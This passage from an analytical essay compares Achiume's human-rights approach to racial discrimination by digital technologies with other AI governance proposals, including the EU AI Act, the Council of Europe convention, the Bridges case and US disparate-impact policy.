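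Bridges won this point without proving, or even alleging, that the software was biased, and the judges noted that there was no clear evidence that it was. A duty to investigate moves the burden that Achiume had complained of in June from the victim to the public authority. It may also force the authority to ask its supplier for more information. The judges recorded in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales* (2020) that an expert witness had said the police could hardly confirm whether the software was biased without knowing what data its makers had trained it on.

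The lower court had been reassured that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it. Comparing two photographs is a different task from choosing patients, but the doctors' small effect on enrolment is a reason to test human checks before relying on them.

Bridges also won because the police had too much freedom to decide whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. For the same reason, the judges found fault with the force's data protection assessment, which the law required. The police had completed it and discussed the right to privacy in it, but they had assumed that their use of the technology was lawful, so they had not dealt with the risks of leaving so much to officers' discretion. A compulsory assessment can therefore be completed and still fail at its purpose, and in this case it took a lawsuit to establish that.

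The result was modest compared with Achiume's remedies. The court declared that the police had acted unlawfully on these points, but the force could correct all three faults and keep using facial recognition, which the civil society groups wanted banned. The ruling came more than two and a half years after the first of the two deployments, and Bridges had the support of Liberty, a civil liberties organisation. Hugh Tomlinson's *R (on the application of Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales* (2020) describes the case as the first successful legal challenge to the technology. One judgment against one police force cannot show how well public bodies carry out such duties when nobody sues them.

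On one of the grounds that Bridges lost, the judges weighed the potentially great benefits of facial recognition against its effect on Bridges himself, which they considered minor. The cameras had scanned many other people too, but the judges refused to give the effect more weight for that reason, writing that it was "not a question of simple multiplication". This reasoning is far from Achiume's structural account of discrimination, which depends on adding up individual effects, since each police stop or low score may be a small matter to a court while their combined effect on a community is large.

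### Weak enforcement, and law that is itself unequal

Bridges' case suggests that domestic courts can enforce human rights law, which partly answers the objection that this law binds only States and that nobody makes them obey it. Bridges relied on the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights, on data protection legislation and on the Equality Act, and an ordinary domestic court decided the case. Achiume's scheme relies on domestic courts for this kind of enforcement, including against companies where national law covers them.

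This answer fails where a government does not want such laws, and fails worst where the government itself discriminates. China has joined the Convention, and Achiume cites the monitoring committee's findings on the treatment of Uighurs, but the committee cannot order China to switch off its cameras. Voluntary ethics would not help the Uighurs either, so weak enforcement is a reason to expect less from human rights law, but not to prefer company principles.

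The other objection is that international law entrenches racial inequality, a view Achiume advances in her own scholarship. Her border reports contain some of the grounds for it. States have kept wide powers over who may enter and stay, and article 1(2) of the Convention excludes distinctions between citizens and non-citizens from its scope. Achiume replies that States cannot use this exclusion to defend the abuses she describes, because people suffer them on account of national origin, race, ethnicity or religion. In 2021 she criticised a tendency in human rights frameworks to focus only on explicit prejudice. Two of the organisations she wanted to reform, IOM and UNHCR, belong to the international system she was asking to protect migrants.

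Achiume works within this law because there is no integrated global framework for governing automated technologies, which, she writes, makes States' existing obligations more important. A new treaty might be better, but the governments whose border policies she criticises would be negotiating it, and it would not protect migrants in the meantime. She does not expect existing law to be enough. In her 2021 report, she writes that there can be no redress for discrimination at digital borders without "a fundamental shift" away from racist and xenophobic politics.

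## How her position compares with other proposals of 2019 to 2022

Achiume relied on existing treaties, while most other proposals of the time put forward new principles. Of eight other prominent proposals, only the European Union's AI Act was meant to become binding law.

A European Commission expert group published *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019, and the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May. That October, Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, reported to the General Assembly on digital technology in welfare systems. In April 2020, Miles Brundage, then at OpenAI, and dozens of co-authors published *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a report on how developers can make claims that other people can verify.

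The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In a report on privacy that September, Michelle Bachelet, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a moratorium on risky AI. The members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that November. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022.

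| Proposal | Legal force | Who bears the duty | Racial discrimination | Prior assessment | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achiume (2020–21) | Reports not binding; they rely on binding treaties | States, and companies through them | Central: direct, indirect and structural | Mandatory for public authorities, with affected groups taking part | Five forms, from restitution to non-repetition |
| OECD (2019) | Not binding | Developers and users of AI; governments | Non-discrimination as a general value | Continuous risk management | A chance to challenge an outcome |
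| EU expert group (2019) | Voluntary | Developers and users of AI | Part of one of seven requirements | Recommended where fundamental rights are at risk | "Adequate redress", with no means of enforcing it |
| Alston (2019) | Report not binding; relies on binding treaties | States, and companies through regulation | One risk among several; the focus is poverty | No set procedure | Accountability through law, without a detailed scheme |
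| Brundage and colleagues (2020) | Voluntary | Mainly developers | Bias as something to test for | Audits and adversarial testing | None |
| AI Act proposal (2021) | Binding once adopted | Mainly companies selling AI; some duties for users | Mainly checks for bias in data | Required for high-risk systems, mostly done by the seller | None for individuals; fines on companies |
| Bachelet (2021) | Report not binding; relies on binding treaties | States and companies | One of several harms; the focus is privacy | Human rights due diligence throughout a system's life | Effective remedies for victims |
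| UNESCO (2021) | Not binding | Member States; developers and users | Race named among other grounds | Ethical impact assessment | States should investigate and redress harm |
| US Blueprint (2022) | Not binding | Designers, developers and users | One of five principles; covers unintended effects | Equity assessments before and during use | Human review and correction |

The US Blueprint came closest to Achiume's view of indirect discrimination, because it counted "unjustified different treatment or impacts" based on race as discrimination, but it created no rights. The AI Act proposal would have created enforceable duties, but it treated race mostly as a possible flaw in data.

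### Poverty, privacy and race

Like Achiume, Alston and Bachelet relied on human rights that States had already accepted. Alston also argued that governments should regulate technology companies through law rather than leave them to ethics codes. He was mainly concerned about governments using technology to monitor and penalise poor people while cutting welfare budgets.

Achiume drew on his report and argued that existing digital welfare states were better described as "discriminatory digital welfare states". One of her examples was Australia's "robo-debt" scheme, under which the government sent about 20,000 letters a week for six months in 2016 and 2017 to people it suspected of having been overpaid benefits. An investigation estimated that 20% to 40% of the letters were false positives, and recipients had to prove that they owed nothing. Achiume held that Indigenous Australians were harmed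 most, since they received benefits at higher rates and faced more barriers to challenging a demand. She did not show that the system made mistakes about them more often, but a flaw that affects all welfare recipients equally can still harm one ethnic group more than another.

She also wrongly described robo-debt as machine learning. The scheme's central calculation spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year, so someone who had worked for only part of the year could seem to have underreported their earnings. A law limited to AI might not have covered the scheme, which is a good reason for her broader term, "emerging digital technologies".

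Alston submitted a brief to a court in The Hague against SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for possible welfare fraud. The court stopped its use in February 2020 because the law behind it violated the right to private life, so the court did not need to decide whether the system discriminated. A privacy claim, also Bachelet's main subject, can be easier to bring than a discrimination claim because a claimant can show what the State did with her own data without first collecting statistics on how it treats other groups.

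Privacy protections do not cover all the harm Achiume describes. India and Kenya required people to enrol in biometric identity systems to obtain certain public services, and she reported that some racial and ethnic minorities were excluded or faced long vetting. Better protection of fingerprints does not help someone who cannot collect a pension because they cannot enrol. India's Supreme Court barred private businesses from demanding the identity number for purposes such as banking, yet Achiume found that they still commonly demanded it.

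Bachelet wanted a broader moratorium than Achiume, who had limited hers to surveillance technology. Bachelet asked States to suspend the sale and use of any AI system that posed a serious risk to human rights until safeguards existed, and to ban systems that could not comply with human rights law.

### Evidence that outsiders can check

Brundage and colleagues also found principles insufficient, partly because outsiders could not tell whether a developer was following them. They wanted developers to make specific claims that evidence could disprove, and recommended ten mechanisms for checking such claims. These included third-party audits, payments to people who discover bias in a system, and a shared record of AI incidents.

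The American health care algorithm shows a limit of this approach. An auditor could have confirmed that it was "race-blind", as its developers claimed, and that it predicted costs accurately, without discovering the bias. Somebody has to decide which claims a developer must prove, and Achiume would base that decision on the legal prohibition of discrimination.

A patient with a legal right but no access to the scores would struggle to prove her case, so she also needs the kind of evidence that Brundage and colleagues wanted. This is one reason Achiume asked public authorities to use only auditable systems. But an audit alone would not give the patient a legal claim.

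### What the AI Act proposal offered people

The European Commission modelled its proposed AI Act on EU safety law for products such as toys and machinery. A company would have to show that a high-risk system met the Act's requirements before selling it. The high-risk list included systems for hiring, credit, welfare, policing and migration. For most of these uses, sellers would assess their own compliance. They would have to examine their data for bias, and could process data on ethnicity where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct that bias. This partly addressed Achiume's complaint that some European countries prevented the collection of such data.

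The proposal gave people harmed by an AI system no right to complain to a regulator, receive an explanation or claim compensation. The Commission expected better records to help them obtain redress under other laws. Fines could reach €30 million or 6% of a company's worldwide turnover, but none of the money would go to the victims.

The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 already prohibited indirect discrimination in employment, health care, education and housing, by both public and private bodies. Once a victim establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the accused body has to disprove it. A patient given a wrongly low score would still have to find those facts. The directive also excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, which makes it less useful to the migrants in Achiume's border reports.

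### The final Act and its delay

The final AI Act, in force since August 2024, is closer to Achiume's recommendations. Article 27 requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first using them. It covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Some of these private users would have been left out of Achiume's compulsory assessments. Everyone covered must identify the groups likely to be affected and the specific risks to them, plan for human oversight and complaints, and notify the regulator. But Article 27 does not require them to design the assessment with the affected groups, which Achiume considered essential.

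The Act's first bans have applied since February 2025. Among other things, they prohibit systems that use biometric data to infer a person's race, with some exceptions for police work, and systems that predict whether an individual will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The second ban generally does not cover software that predicts where crimes will occur, such as PredPol, which the Los Angeles police used to analyse ten years of crime records and make predictions for the next 12 hours. Achiume's objection to biased police records applies to this software too. UN experts have asked States to prohibit predictive policing as such, according to JURIST's *UN says use of artificial intelligence must comply with international human rights*.

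Article 85 now lets anyone who believes that somebody has broken the Act complain to a regulator. Under article 86, a person can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects her, if the system is listed as high-risk. Neither article provides compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system had caused harm, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal. Equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination, may be able to use the Act more effectively. The Council of Europe has published guidance on how they can use it in areas such as welfare and policing, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe unveils AI discrimination playbook for regulators*.

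Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate. The postponement includes article 27, so a public hospital in the EU that used the American algorithm to choose patients for extra care would probably not have to assess the effects on their rights until December 2027, eight years after Obermeyer and colleagues published their study. Lawmakers can therefore delay binding duties much as companies can delay voluntary ones, but lawmakers have to do it publicly, by amending the law.

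### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation of 46 States that is separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI and human rights for signature in September 2024. States that join must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks to human rights, and consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban. Article 10 also commits them to measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities", which is close to Achiume's idea of substantive equality. The preamble names the UN conventions on children and on people with disabilities but not the Racial Discrimination Convention. This omission should have little legal effect, because article 10 refers to the prohibition of discrimination in all applicable international law.

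The convention promises remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations", meaning obligations the State already has. Its main addition for victims is practical, as it requires States to adopt measures that give affected people enough information to contest a decision and an effective way to complain. However, States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, and governments could also use this exemption for border surveillance.

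Companies have less certain duties than public authorities under the Council of Europe's AI convention. A State must apply the convention to public authorities and to private bodies acting for them, but for other companies it can choose between the same obligations and "other appropriate measures". Norway has declared that it will apply the same obligations and Ukraine that it will take other measures, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* on Overheid.nl, a Dutch government database. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors equally, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Civil society groups had asked the negotiators to avoid such a double standard and felt ignored, according to Access Now's *UN Global Digital Compact*.

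The convention is also a long way from binding most of the States that negotiated it. On 23 October 2026, Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. According to Eunews, the convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three by members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so the Act's delay will also delay much of what the convention would require of them.

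In March 2026, the Council of Europe adopted a more detailed text on discrimination, *Recommendation CM/Rec(2026)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States*. It asks governments to introduce impact assessments, carried out by both sellers and users of AI before deployment. It recommends compensation for victims and asks States to consider shifting the burden of proof where a company allegedly did nothing to prevent bias. It also recognises that a system can comply with AI law and still discriminate. These measures would answer several of Achiume's complaints, but the Council of the European Union described the recommendation as legally non-binding in *Council Decision on the position to be taken*.

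### Her successor and the US order

Ashwini K.P., an Indian political scientist, succeeded Achiume as Special Rapporteur in 2022 and reported on AI to the Human Rights Council in 2024. She kept Achiume's emphasis on systemic racism, including in predictive policing. Her main recommendation, broader than Achiume's, was that States make human rights due diligence legally binding in the development and deployment of all AI, with explicit criteria for racial and ethnic bias. A private insurer would then have to test the health care algorithm. She also asked States to consider prohibiting systems with unacceptable human rights risks.

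The United States has since weakened its protection against indirect discrimination, which American law calls "disparate impact". In an executive order of 23 April 2025, President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for bodies that receive its funding.

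According to the order, such liability pushes employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits, and so conflicts with treating people as individuals. Achiume had rejected this kind of "colour-blind" approach in 2020 because treating everyone the same can preserve the results of past discrimination. The health care algorithm is a good example of her point.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so employees can still sue over disparate impact under the employment provisions of the Civil Rights Act, which Congress amended in 1991. The Act also forbids racial discrimination by hospitals that receive federal money, but the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that individuals cannot sue to enforce the disparate-impact regulations under that part of the Act. Patients therefore depend on federal agencies to enforce those regulations, and the president has now told the agencies to focus on other work.

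The United States joined the Racial Discrimination Convention in 1994 and is still bound by it, including its reference to discriminatory "effect". But when it joined, it declared that its courts could not apply the treaty without further legislation. Achiume's reliance on treaties therefore does much more to preserve the obligation through a change of president than to help victims enforce it.

### A new treaty or non-binding norms first

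Some researchers want a new treaty for AI. Kriebitz and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting and Advancing Human Rights in Global AI Ecosystems*, called for a comprehensive framework under international law. According to Rutgers University, more than twenty researchers and experts worked on the paper, which was to be presented at a side event of the UN Human Rights Council that March. The next edition, Globethics' *Promoting and advancing human rights in global AI ecosystems* (2026), proposes a binding "Munich Convention on AI, Data, and Human Rights". It argues that current rules are fragmented, inconsistently enforced and mostly led by Western countries. No African State had signed the Council of Europe's convention by October 2026, which gives some support to the last point.

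In *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, Yuval Shany (2025), an international lawyer who formerly chaired the UN Human Rights Committee, sets out seven principles and recommends non-binding "soft law" for now. In a comment for the University of Oxford (2025), he argued that States should not wait, because safeguards might be too expensive or impossible to add later. He also argued that an AI bill of human rights could reduce uncertainty about the duties of companies and regulators.

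The history of the Racial Discrimination Convention supports Shany's position. The UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against racial discrimination in 1963 and the treaty only two years later. Countries have also been slow to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention, which is another reason not to rely on a treaty alone. But soft law does not always lead to binding law. UNESCO's members agreed on non-binding norms for AI in 2021, and five years later the UN still has no binding treaty on the subject.

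Achiume's position does not settle whether Shany's bill or a new treaty should come first. She praised the Toronto Declaration, which is voluntary, because it explains duties that States already have, and Shany's bill could do the same. She would object if governments used the bill to justify postponing legislation. A new treaty carries a similar risk, because a government that had not joined it might claim to have no duties concerning AI. Article 21 of the Council of Europe's convention addresses part of this problem by stating that nothing in the convention limits human rights obligations a State has accepted elsewhere.
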